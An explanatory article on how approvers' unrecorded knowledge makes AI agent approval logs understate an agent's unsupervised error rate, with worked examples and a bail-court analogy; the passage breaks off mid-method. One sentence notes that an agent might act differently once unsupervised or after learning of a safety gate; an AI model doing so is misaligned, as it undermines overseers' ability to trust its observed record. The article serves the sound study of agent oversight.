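# Unrecorded approver knowledge as a hidden confounder in agent evaluation

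## What an approval log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many organisations require a person, the approver, to allow or block certain actions before the agent takes them. Software records the proposed actions, the approver's decisions, and the outcomes of the actions that went ahead in an approval log. Evaluators can calculate an error rate from this log, but the rate is hard to interpret when approvers act on facts, context or hunches that the log does not contain. Statisticians call this unrecorded knowledge a hidden confounder if it influences the decision and is also related to whether the action would have gone wrong.

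Suppose a coding agent at a software company proposes a command that deletes last year's rows from a customer table. The command is technically correct and follows the agent's instructions. The developer heard in a meeting that morning that auditors still need those rows, so she answers "No". The log records the name of the tool, the word "reject" and a code showing that a user made the decision, but nothing about the meeting.

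### The record of a single decision

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a log format of this kind. Organisations can export its activity as telemetry, a stream of structured events. One of these, the tool_decision event, marks each acceptance or rejection of a tool call, which is a single proposed action such as a shell command or a file edit. Besides timestamps and identifiers for the user and session, Anthropic lists these main fields:

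| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| tool_name | The tool that the agent wants to use, such as Bash (shell commands) or Edit |
| decision | "accept" or "reject" |
| source | Where the decision came from: configuration, an automated hook, or one of four user responses |
| permission_mode | The approval regime in force at the time |
| classifier_verdict | The result of an automatic safety review, where one took place |
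| tool_parameters | The command or other details, if the organisation has switched on detailed logging |

The log has no field for the person's reason. When the automatic reviewer blocks a call, detailed logging can add the name of the built-in rule behind the block, such as "data_exfiltration". For a human rejection, the log records only the code "user_reject", or "user_abort" if the user dismissed the prompt without answering. Both count as rejections, although someone who closes a prompt may have formed no view of the action.

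When a developer picks "Yes, and don't ask again", they save a rule. In interactive sessions, Claude Code then sets the source field to "config" for later calls that match the rule, as it does for other automatic decisions. One judgement, based on what the developer knew that day, can therefore govern many later actions that the log attributes to configuration. An analyst studying human approval has to separate these calls from the ones a person looked at.

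Claude Code records outcomes in a separate event, tool_result, which it emits only after a tool has run, so a rejected call has no such event. The success field covers only the tool's execution, so a command that deletes the wrong rows without a technical fault would presumably count as a success. Evidence of such errors often has to come from elsewhere, such as a later repair or an incident report.

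Detailed logging is off by default, and the event then omits the command, so a test run and a database deletion both appear as "Bash". Other products' logs are similarly sparse. For Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, the documentation lists only the tool name, the decision and its source beyond the standard attributes. For Codex, a rival coding agent, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes the corresponding event as recording whether the action was approved or denied and whether the decision came from configuration or the user.

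A fuller transcript would help somewhat. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should examine an agent's inputs, execution and outputs instead of relying on final scores. An analyst can use identifiers in the tool_decision event to match it to the session transcript, though the transcript format can change with any release. If the developer had mentioned the audit earlier in the conversation, the analyst could find that mention in the transcript.

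The transcript might also preserve a note from the approver. On most Claude Code permission prompts, the user can attach an optional note to "Yes" or "No", and the agent receives a note on a refusal as the reason for the denial. The note's purpose is to steer the agent. "Use the archive table instead" would do that, but an evaluator reading it would learn nothing about the auditors.

*Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes stricter approval records to address a related problem. An entry recording that Alice approved something does not identify the artifact, execution path or policy version that her approval covered. The proposed system binds each decision to the relevant evidence, policy and path. The record would then show what Alice approved and on what documented basis, but it would still omit anything else she knew unless she wrote it down.

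### Four kinds of unrecorded knowledge

The meeting about the audit is an example of the approver learning facts from another channel, such as a conversation, chat message or phone call that the agent cannot see. These facts are often easy to state, and they often expire. Once the auditors have finished, the same deletion becomes harmless, so two proposals with identical log entries can differ in whether they would cause damage.

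Knowledge of the surrounding system lasts longer. An engineer may know that a test server shares a disk with the live one, or that a nightly job reads a file that looks unused. Some of this is in documentation the agent could consult, and some is known only to people who have worked there for years. An approver may apply it to dozens of decisions without thinking of it as a reason that needs recording.

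Approvers also have hunches that they cannot put into words. An experienced engineer may block a command because something about it feels wrong. A comment field would capture little of this knowledge, since the engineer would leave it empty or supply a reason afterward. Whether hunches predict errors has to be tested, and the answer may well vary between people and tasks.

Finally, an approver's preferences can change a decision without having any bearing on whether the action would have gone wrong. A developer may reject an edit because she likes a different library or wants to write that part herself. Whether an objection is a preference or knowledge about errors depends on how the evaluator defines an error. An objection to style is a preference if an error means a failed test, but it is knowledge about errors if unmaintainable code counts as an error. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding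 that maintainers of software projects would not merge half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a test of coding agents on real software issues. They list readability, style and long-term maintainability among the qualities that benchmarks often fail to capture.

A bare "reject" may stand for any of the four, or a mixture. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) provides experimental evidence that information of this kind changes decisions. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and 39 of 120 when they saw a chronological log with further facts. Approval of legitimate requests fell much less, from 91.7% to 87.5%, so the added facts made approval depend more closely on whether a request was unsafe. The researchers supplied the facts and knew who had received them, whereas the reader of an ordinary approval log doesn't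 know which facts the approver had.

### Definitions in words and symbols

Four symbols are enough to state the problem for a single proposed action:

- A is the approval decision: 1 if the approver allows the action and 0 if the approver blocks it.
- X is the record: everything about the proposed action and its setting that the log holds at the moment of the decision.
- U is the unrecorded approver knowledge.
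- Y is the error that would occur if the agent executed the action: 1 if it would be an error and 0 if not.

Y has a value for blocked actions too. The deletion in the example has Y = 1, although it never took place. The logged error rate is the share of approved and executed actions that turned out to be errors, P(Y = 1 | A = 1). The unsupervised error rate is the share of all proposed actions that would be errors if the agent executed them all without approval, P(Y = 1).

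Machine-learning researchers call known outcomes "labels", and they call labels *selective* when a human decision determines whether the outcome is observed. In an approval log, the outcome Y is visible only if a person approved the action (A = 1). An analyst wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome given the record, but the data supply P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1), the same chance among approved cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this problem using a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data show whether a child was later placed outside the home only for the reports that the workers selected.

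Selective labels need not be fatal, because the gaps in the data may be harmless. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. The central condition is that the data are *missing at random*: once we take the recorded information into account, whether an outcome is missing does not depend on its value. For the approval log this means

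P(A = 1 | X, Y) = P(A = 1 | X).

The name *missing at random* can mislead, because approval may depend on the record to any degree. An approver who blocks every deletion with probability 0.9 and every other command with probability 0.1 satisfies the condition if the log identifies deletions and nothing else affects her decisions. The stricter condition, *missing completely at random*, requires every case to have the same probability of a missing outcome, as *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains. An approver who decided every case by tossing a coin would meet it. If whether an outcome is missing still depends on its unseen value after the analyst has accounted for X, the outcomes are *missing not at random*.

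Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of decisions and treatments, arrives at the same place from another direction. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among cases with the same recorded information, the decision is independent of what the outcome would be under each decision. Rosenbaum and Rubin gave it its standard form in 1983, in a paper on observational studies. Write Y₁ for the outcome if the approver allows the action and Y₀ for the outcome if she blocks it. The condition is then (Y₁, Y₀) ⊥ A | X, where ⊥ stands for "is independent of". A blocked action cannot be an executed error, so Y₀ is always 0 and Y₁ is simply Y. What remains is

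Y ⊥ A | X.

Independence is symmetric, so this is the same requirement as missing at random. The two coincide in an approval log because one variable, A, is both the decision under study and what determines whether the outcome is observed.

A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded factor that influences both the decision and the outcome. To see how it breaks the condition, let U take two values: 1 if the approver knows of something that speaks against the action and 0 if she does not. Assume also that X and U together account for any link between her decision and the outcome. Then, for actions with the same record X,

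P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X) = [P(Y = 1 | X, U = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X, U = 0)] × [P(U = 1 | X, A = 1) − P(U = 1 | X)].

The first bracket measures how much more often an action goes wrong when the approver has a warning about it. The second measures how much approval changes the share of actions that carry a warning. If either is zero, there is no gap. Preferences unrelated to error make the first bracket zero, so they do not confound the error rate even when they lead to many rejections. Knowledge the approver never acts on makes the second bracket zero. If warnings predict errors and she blocks more of the actions she has warnings about, neither bracket is zero, both assumptions fail, and the logged error rate for that record is too low.

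The approver never observes Y, but her decision depends on it through U. Among deletion commands with identical log entries, she is more likely to have heard something about the harmful ones, so she blocks those more often. The fact that makes such a command harmful can also lead her to block it, in which case its outcome is never observed.

A larger log of the same kind does not fix this, because more entries only make the estimate of P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1) more precise, and that is the wrong quantity. The analyst cannot detect the problem from the log either, because testing the assumption would require the outcomes of blocked actions. Logging the developer's reason in usable form does help, because it moves the reason from U to X and lets the analyst compare cases that match on it. Whether an approver's knowledge confounds an evaluation therefore depends partly on how the organisation has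 configured its logging.

Methods that correct for selection can fail even when U plays no part. They usually need every type of case to have some chance of approval, P(A = 1 | X) > 0, a condition called positivity. If a settings rule or every approver always denies a certain command, the log has no outcomes for that command. For cases that people consistently screen out, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the human prediction as the outcome, assuming that consistent experts are probably right. They add that this neither solves nor worsens the problem of people having information that is missing from the data.

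### Performance data and the decision to relax approval

These distinctions matter because developers have reason to supervise an agent less if it has performed well in the past. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, which notes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It advises developers to use data on an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when they can relax approval requirements, rather than fixing the level of autonomy in advance.

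The advice is sensible, but its usefulness depends on where the performance data come from. They could come from tests in which the agent acts without an approver, though the approval log is easier to obtain and practitioners already use it to adjust permissions. *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends loosening the rule for a kind of shell command when users approve nearly all requests to run it (it gives 95% as an example). This is probably right for a command that runs a test suite, since an approver is unlikely to know of any danger in it. For commands that alter a shared database, the few rejections may be the cases in which somebody knew about an audit. A more permissive rule removes the approver and her knowledge, so the decision to adopt it depends on P(Y = 1), but the log only provides P(Y = 1 | A = 1), the probability for approved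 commands.

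## How unrecorded knowledge makes the logged error rate too low

The difference between P(Y = 1 | A = 1) and P(Y = 1) depends on the share of proposals the approver rejects and on how much more often those proposals would have gone wrong than the ones she approved. An analyst can calculate the share from the log, but needs other evidence to estimate how much more often the rejected proposals would have gone wrong.

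### The bias identity

For any set of proposals, let a be the approval rate, e₁ the error rate among approved actions, and e₀ the rate at which the rejected actions would have been errors. The logged error rate is e₁. The unsupervised error rate, q, is a weighted average of the two:

q = a·e₁ + (1 − a)·e₀.

Subtracting e₁ from both sides gives the bias identity:

q − e₁ = (1 − a)(e₀ − e₁).

This is arithmetic and requires no assumption about how the approver thinks. The logged rate is too low whenever the rejected actions would have gone wrong more often than the approved ones did. The identity holds the agent's proposals fixed, but an agent might propose different actions once nobody supervises it. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging changes to deployed agents from their logs, treats fixed proposals as a separate assumption, because an agent that has heard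 about a new safety gate may behave differently before the gate acts.

The identity also holds among actions with the same record X. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) uses it for loans, bail and medical tests, where labels are also selective. The paper calls the difference e₀(x) − e₁(x) the confounding function, δ(x). Unconfoundedness means that δ(x) is zero for every x.

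There is an equivalent form that uses the covariance between approval and error. Because A and Y are both 0 or 1, the share of proposals that are both approved and errors is a(X)·e₁(X). The covariance is that share minus a(X)·q(X), so

q(X) − e₁(X) = −Cov(A, Y | X) / a(X).

If X and U together account for any link between the decision and the outcome, this covariance equals the covariance between P(A = 1 | X, U) and P(Y = 1 | X, U) as U varies. The logged error rate is too low when the covariance is negative, which means that the values of U that make approval more likely tend to be those that make an error less likely.

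In a log with many kinds of action, part of the overall gap arises because approvers reject visibly risky kinds more often. An analyst can remove that part by weighting each kind's logged error rate by its share of all proposals. The remaining gap is the average of (1 − a(X))·δ(X), which no reweighting by recorded facts can remove.

### Ten thousand proposals with the same record

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals that look identical in the log. For 1,000 of them the approver knows of a problem, and 600 of those would be errors. Of the other 9,000, 180 would be errors. She rejects 800 of the first group and 200 of the second, at random within each group. In expectation the counts are:

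| | Proposals | Would be errors | Rejected | Executed | Errors among executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver knows of a problem | 1,000 | 600 | 800 | 200 | 120 |
| Approver knows of none | 9,000 | 180 | 200 | 8,800 | 176 |
| Total | 10,000 | 780 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 296 |

From the bottom row, the log contains only the 9,000 executed actions, their 296 errors and the 1,000 rejections. The logged error rate is 296/9,000, or 3.3%, while the unsupervised rate is 780/10,000, or 7.8%. Of the rejected actions, 480 + 4 = 484 would have been errors, so e₀ is 48.4%. The identity then gives a gap of 0.1 × (0.484 − 0.033), or about 4.5 percentage points.

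The approver in this example isn't especially accurate, since 516 of her 1,000 rejections stop actions that would have been fine. The logged error rate is still less than half the true rate. It is too low whenever rejected actions contain a higher share of errors than approved actions do. An evaluator who took 3.3% as the agent's error rate would expect about 33 extra errors from letting the 1,000 rejected actions through, but there would be 484.

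Without further assumptions, the log only places the unsupervised error rate between 3.0% and 13.0%. The lower bound (296/10,000) assumes that none of the rejected actions would have been errors, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have been. The width of this worst-case range equals the rejection rate, so with an approval rate of 97% the range would be three percentage points wide.

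Analysts can narrow the range by assuming that rejected actions would have gone wrong at no more than some multiple of the logged rate. Rambachan and colleagues provide methods for doing so, but analysts must base the assumption on something other than the log. Here, assuming a multiple of at most five would put the upper limit at 4.6%, well below the true rate of 7.8%, because the actual multiple is nearly fifteen.

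### Reading the approved rate as the agent's rate

The 3.3% figure correctly measures how often executed actions go wrong while this approver is at work, so it describes the agent and the approver together. It is a mistake to quote it as a property of the agent alone, for instance when comparing two models or deciding whether to drop approval.

The approval experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* shows how far the logged error rate can move while the agent's proposals stay the same. Half of the requests in each condition were unsafe. With a conventional prompt, 37.5% of the requests that participants approved were unsafe. With the researchers' prompt, which focused on an action's consequences, participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests and 103 of 120 legitimate ones, so the unsafe share fell to 22%. Someone who saw only the approved requests could easily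 have concluded that the agent had improved. The researchers attribute most of the fall in unsafe approvals to the added information. Their comparison of two layouts with the same facts was inconclusive.

Other fields have the same problem. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures computed only from observed outcomes may misstate how well an algorithm performs. They connect this to the EU AI Act, which requires appropriate accuracy from high-risk systems, because an assessment based on selected outcomes could misjudge that accuracy.

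### Filling in rejected actions from approved ones

The usual way to estimate the missing outcomes is to find approved actions with the same record and assume that the rejected ones would have turned out similarly. In the example, this gives the 1,000 rejected actions an error rate of 3.3%, or 33 errors, so the estimate for all 10,000 is still 3.3%. The method replaces e₀ with e₁, and a·e₁ + (1 − a)·e₁ = e₁. A machine-learning model trained on the approved actions would do the same, since it also predicts from the record.

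The problem is that the approver has already separated the look-alike cases. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the general situation in a causal diagram, where the recorded facts affect both the person's decision and the algorithm's prediction, but unobserved context affects only the person's decision. Its examples are a physician with real-time test results and a social worker who has heard details on the phone.

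Lenders have long filled in outcomes in this way. Rambachan and colleagues describe how researchers in consumer finance make coarse adjustments to the default rate among accepted applicants and apply the result to rejected ones. Using data on personal loans from a large Australian bank, they found that ignoring unobserved confounding made a benchmark credit score look more accurate for higher-income applications than for lower-income ones. They then calculated how much confounding it would take for the difference to disappear. An evaluator comparing two agents could similarly calculate how much worse the rejected actions of the apparently better agent would have to be for its advantage to disappear.

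### Collecting more data

In the example, a larger log gives a more precise estimate of the wrong error rate. After 100 proposals, the log might hold 90 executed actions and three errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 9.4%. The interval narrows to about 2.9% to 3.7% after 10,000 proposals, and to about 3.25% to 3.33% after a million. The smallest log is the least misleading because only its interval is wide enough to include the true rate of 7.8%.

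The same problem has occurred in large surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared two surveys with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In March 2021, the surveys overestimated state-level uptake by 16 and 9 percentage points, although each had more than 10,000 respondents. As a biased sample grows, bias makes up a larger share of the total error, but standard uncertainty formulas leave bias out.

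The loss of information can be large. Meng calculated in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* that self-reports of support for Donald Trump from 1% of eligible US voters, about 2.3 million people, gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of 400. In the approval example, the approver's decisions track errors much more closely than responding tracked support for Trump. By the same calculation, the 9,000 logged outcomes estimate the unsupervised rate about as well as 35 proposals chosen at random and executed without approval.

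More entries also don't help when the log omits a fact about the outcome. Zhao and colleagues describe a log that records whether an episode caused harm but not when. An analyst can't tell from such a log whether stopping earlier would have prevented the harm, however many episodes it contains. They advise organisations to log the most permissive safe gate and use that log to work out how stricter gates would have performed. Working out a looser gate's performance from a strict gate's log requires either comparable cases in the log or bounds. Removing an approver loosens the gate, so estimating its effect has the same requirement.

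### Tasks that never reach the log

People also choose which tasks to give an agent. If a developer privately expects the agent to do badly on one task and well on another, she may hand over only the second. This selection happens before the log begins, so the log doesn't record it.

METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, has described this kind of selection in its own work. In August 2025 it began an experiment on how much AI tools speed up experienced open-source developers. The 57 participants listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly assigned each to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours. Random assignment couldn't correct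 for this, because the withheld tasks never entered the experiment.

A participant in METR's earlier experiment describes the same habit in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The developer recalls not wanting to risk a "no AI" assignment on tasks that seemed important or daunting. The developer also kept back large, open-ended projects because they were harder to describe for the study, although AI might have sped them up more.

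In METR's case, the selection probably made AI look less useful than it was. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup because the missing tasks were ones on which developers expected AI to help most. This is evidence that private selection occurs, but not that it always makes the agent look better than it is.

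An ordinary approval log plausibly has the opposite bias. The tasks that METR's developers kept out of the study are the ones they would gladly have given to an agent in their normal work. Suppose a team has 1,000 tasks and gives 600 of them to an agent. If the agent would fail on 5% of those 600 and 20% of the other 400, its failure rate across all the tasks would be 11%, but the failure rate in the log would be 5%, even if nobody ever rejected an action. The size of the effect depends on how well people predict an agent's failures, and METR warns that developers' own estimates of AI speedup can be quite unreliable. Some people may also hand over tasks they have given up on, which would make the agent look worse than it is.

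Tasks that people withhold from the agent are harder to account for than rejected actions because they leave no log entry. The analyst doesn't know how many there were, so can't calculate even a worst-case range for the error rate. These missing tasks matter if the organisation plans to let the agent work through the whole queue, but not if people will keep choosing its tasks as they do now, because the relevant rate is then the one among chosen tasks.

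### Granting autonomy where the screening is best

If approvers know more about some types of task than others, an organisation that relaxes approval first where the logged error rate is lowest may remove the approvers who are preventing the most errors.

Suppose the agent's unsupervised error rate is 7.8% on both changes to a customer database and changes to build scripts. For the database changes, the approver has the knowledge described in the example, while for the build scripts, the approver knows only what is in the record and rejects one in ten proposals at random.

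| | Database changes | Build-script changes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Would be errors if all were executed | 780 | 780 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors among executed actions | 296 | 702 |
| Logged error rate | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| Errors added by removing approval | 484 | 78 |

Suppose the organisation removes approval wherever the logged error rate is below 5%. The agent could then change the database without approval, and errors there would rise from 296 to 780. The build scripts would still need approval, which prevents only 78 errors there. Comparing approval rates would not reveal the problem, because they are identical for both jobs. The agent is equally reliable at both, and the logged error rates differ only because the database approvers know more.

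Real task types also differ in true difficulty, so a low logged rate may mean that the task is easy. The danger is greatest when the differences between approvers are large compared with the differences between tasks. After the change, the organisation would see the database errors, because every action would have an outcome, but only after the agent had made them.

### Adjusting for the approver's identity

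Adjusting for differences in strictness between approvers can make the estimated error rate less accurate. An analyst might make this adjustment by calculating an error rate for each approver and averaging the results.

Suppose two approvers each receive a random half of the 10,000 proposals. The lenient one approves everything, so her 5,000 executed actions include 390 errors, or 7.8%. The strict one rejects every proposal that she knows has a problem and a random half of the rest. She approves 2,250 actions, of which 45 are errors, or 2.0%. Pooling the two gives 435 errors in 7,250 actions, or 6.0%. Adjusting for the approver weights the two rates equally, because each approver received the same number of proposals, and gives 4.9%. The adjustment increases the bias from 1.8 points to 2.9.

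Pooling does better here because the lenient approver contributes more of the executed actions, and her rate is the accurate one. Adjusting shifts weight to the strict approver, whose approved actions are the most heavily screened. In general,

pooled rate − adjusted rate = Cov(a_z, e_z) / a,

where a_z and e_z are the approval rate and logged error rate of approver z, and the covariance gives each approver weight in proportion to the proposals she received. If approvers who let more through also have higher logged error rates, the adjusted rate is the lower of the two. When both are already too low, that makes matters worse.

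Statisticians call this *bias amplification*. It typically involves an *instrumental variable*, which affects the decision, is unrelated to the hidden confounder and affects the outcome only through the decision. An approver's strictness fits this description if proposals are assigned to approvers at random. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2012) shows that in a linear model with standardised variables, adjusting for such a variable multiplies the existing bias by 1/(1 − c²), where c is the strength of its effect on the decision. With c = 0.5 the bias grows by a third, and with c = 0.8 it nearly triples. These figures don't apply directly to a log, because approval is a yes-or-no decision, but the same reasoning does. Once the analyst holds the approver fixed, differences in strictness can no longer explain why some proposals were approved and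 others weren't, so private knowledge accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation.

Amplification is common, though not universal, outside linear models. In *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) prove that it occurs when the instrument and the confounder each push the decision in a consistent direction, their effects on the decision add or multiply, and the confounder also pushes the outcome in a consistent direction. They also drew the probabilities for a model with binary variables at random a million times, and adjusting for the instrument gave the larger bias in about 68% of cases. Because these cases were randomly generated, the percentage is little guide to how often amplification occurs in real data.

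Adjustment can also help. Suppose that a skilled approver rejects only proposals she knows have a problem, while a novice rejects half of hers at random. The skilled approver approves 4,500 of 5,000 actions, with an error rate of 2.0%, and the novice approves 2,500, with an error rate of 7.8%. The pooled rate is 4.1% and the adjusted rate is 4.9%, which is closer to 7.8%. The covariance is negative here because the approver who approves more has the lower logged error rate.

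Adjusting for the approver's identity may also help if proposals don't reach approvers at random. When senior engineers receive the riskiest proposals, the approver's identity is related to the action's risk, so ignoring it leaves out a real confounder. Pearl (2011), in *Invited Commentary*, describes a trade-off, because adjusting for a variable removes some confounding but may amplify the bias that remains. In his linear model, the trade-off becomes less favourable to adjustment the better the variable predicts the decision.

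Ding and colleagues suggest running the analysis with and without the variable, and worrying about amplification only if the results differ. For an approval log, matching results don't show that the logged error rate is accurate. If two approvers both behaved like the one in the original example, the pooled and adjusted rates would both be 3.3%, but the true rate would still be 7.8%. If the results do differ, and proposals reach approvers at random, the difference is evidence that approvers are acting on hidden knowledge. The outcomes of proposals accepted by lenient approvers can then help reveal what stricter ones screened out, as in comparisons across judges.

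### When the bias vanishes or reverses

The bias identity gives a gap of zero when the approver rejects nothing, or when the rejected actions would have gone wrong as often as the approved ones. Random rejection meets the second condition on average. If the approver in the example had rejected 1,000 proposals at random, on average 78 would have been errors, and the log would have contained 702 errors in 9,000 actions, which is the correct rate of 7.8%.

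Rejecting actions on taste has the same effect as rejecting them at random if the taste is unrelated to errors, but the two are often related. If a developer rejects code because she dislikes an unfamiliar library, and code that uses the library also breaks more often, her rejections screen out errors even though she has no particular error in mind. The evaluator needs to know how the rejected actions would have turned out, and the approver's motive is only indirect evidence of that.

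The bias reverses when approvers mostly reject sound actions. An approver may distrust long commands that are safer than short ones, or act on a false rumour. If all 1,000 rejected proposals had been sound, the log would have contained 780 errors in 9,000 actions, or 8.7%, and the agent would have looked worse than it was. A few mistaken rejections aren't enough to reverse the bias. In the approval experiment, participants who saw the researchers' consequence-based prompt rejected 17 legitimate requests and 91 unsafe ones. Unsafe requests therefore made up 84% of those they rejected, compared with 22% of those they approved.

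When rejections are rare, the logged error rate can underestimate the true rate by a large proportion but overestimate it only slightly. If approvers reject only sound actions, the logged rate is q/a, so with a 90% approval rate it can exceed the true rate by at most a ninth. But if the approver had caught all 780 errors within her 1,000 rejections, the logged rate would have been zero.

An approver may also know something reassuring that the log doesn't record. A command that looks alarming in the log may be harmless because the developer made a backup an hour earlier. If she approves alarming commands only when she knows of such a backup, the approved ones will be safer than the rejected ones, and the log will again make the agent look too reliable. The sign of e₀ − e₁ is the same whether her knowledge leads her to approve or to reject.

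The gap can also be zero by accident. One approver may catch errors while another blocks sound actions, and these effects may cancel out across the whole log. The logged rate would then be accurate only for the two approvers combined, and it would become inaccurate as soon as one of them took on more of the work.

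## Bail judges and what they know about defendants

Economists have studied the same problem in bail courts, where many judges draw their cases almost at random from a common pool. Soon after an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant goes free until trial or waits in jail. Release corresponds to approval, and misconduct before trial (a missed court date or a new arrest) corresponds to an error. Defendants in jail can commit neither kind of misconduct, so the labels are selective. The misconduct rate among released defendants corresponds to the logged error rate, and the rate if judges released everyone corresponds to the unsupervised error rate.

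Inquest's *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue* describes an arraignment, a defendant's first appearance before a judge, in New York City. A prosecutor summarises the charges, a defence lawyer who may have met the client moments earlier argues for release, and the judge reviews the file and decides, sometimes within minutes. The judge can see whether the defendant seems drunk or confused and whether relatives have come to court. Researchers who work from court data see the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not what happened in the courtroom.

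### Predicted risk and release in New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, analysed 758,027 bail decisions that New York City judges made between 2008 and 2013. The judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return, so the main outcome is missed court dates, which the paper often calls "crime" for short.

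The researchers predicted this outcome with gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs were facts the judge also had, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record. They trained and tested the model on separate groups of released defendants. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

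Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. This reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no change in crime. However, the simulation released some defendants whom the judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done. It estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files, so it would overstate the gain if judges had jailed people for risks that they saw only in court.

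Judges may also have aims other than preventing missed court dates. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) counts a "systematic prediction mistake" only where a judge misjudges the risk of groups of defendants with given recorded characteristics, not where the judge prefers bail for certain cases. This distinction is hard to apply because nobody observes a judge's preferences directly. Kleinberg and colleagues checked two likely preferences, reducing violent crime and reducing racial disparities. Their simulated policy could reduce both at once, along with every other category of crime, so neither preference would explain the judges' worse results.

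### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in judges' leniency to learn about defendants whom judges jailed. Judges in New York rotate through arraignment shifts, and a defendant gets whichever judge is on duty. Lenient and strict judges who hear cases in the same part of the city at similar times should therefore see similar defendants on average, including in ways that no file records. Lenient judges release some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and the court then observes what those defendants do.

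Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants at random:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 70 |
| Jailed | 10 | 30 |
| Missed court after release | 25 | 16 |

The strict judge jails 20 more people and has nine fewer missed court dates. If she jails the same kinds of people as her colleague plus 20 more, then nine of those 20, or 45%, would have missed court if released. An analyst can calculate this rate without knowing why she jailed them.

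Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency and examined which additional defendants the stricter groups jailed. These defendants came from across the range of predicted risk, whereas the model would have jailed the riskiest first. By following the model, the stricter judges could have achieved the same fall in crime while jailing 48% as many additional people, or a 76% larger fall while jailing the same number. This evidence is stronger than the simulation of the full policy because it relies on the observed outcomes of people whom lenient judges released.

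The comparison assumes that defendants are assigned to judges almost at random and that judges affect the outcome only through the decision to release or jail. The 45% figure also assumes monotonicity, meaning that the strict judge would release nobody whom the lenient judge would jail. If each judge would release some defendants whom the other would jail, the difference of nine missed court dates is a net figure for two groups that the analyst can't separate.

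### A model of the judges' own decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict what judges would decide from the recorded facts. This "predicted judge" reproduces the judges' habits, including mistaken ones, so if judges put too much weight on the current charge, the model does too. It leaves out anything that made judges treat defendants with the same recorded facts differently, whether that was a useful observation, a bad mood or the defendant's appearance.

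The predicted judge did better than the real ones. It should have done worse if those unrecorded influences helped on balance. The researchers concluded that inconsistency hurt the judges' decisions more than their private information helped, and that, whatever the unobserved influences were, "the net result is to create noise, not signal".

Pure noise, like the random rejections in the approval example, wouldn't bias the logged error rate. But the test measures only the net effect of knowledge and noise, so some confounding can remain when noise has the larger effect. Suppose 100 defendants have a serious file and 100 have a mild one. If all were released, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second would miss court. A judge jails 60 of the first group, including 27 who would have missed court, and 40 of the second, including five who would have. The predicted judge also jails 100 people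 but takes everyone with a serious file. It prevents 40 missed court dates, compared with the judge's 32.

The judge nevertheless knew something beyond what was in the file, because among defendants with a serious file, 45% of those she jailed would have missed court, compared with 32.5% of those she released. An analyst who treated the released defendants as typical would estimate the risk for that file at 32.5%, when it is 40%. The New York result is therefore good evidence that judges added more noise than information, but it doesn't show that the outcomes of released defendants are an unbiased sample.

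### Contraction and the most lenient judge

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, turned the comparison of lenient and strict judges into a general method, which they called contraction. It estimates how a prediction model would perform at a chosen release rate without filling in any missing outcomes. For the two judges in the table it works as follows:

1. Take the caseload of the most lenient judge, who released 90 of 100 defendants.
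2. Choose a lower release rate to test. Here it is 70%, to match the strict judge.
3. Rank the 90 released defendants by the model's predicted risk.
4. Remove the riskiest until 70 remain, and treat the 20 removed as jailed, along with the ten whom the judge jailed herself.
5. Count the missed court dates among the remaining 70 and divide by all 100 defendants.

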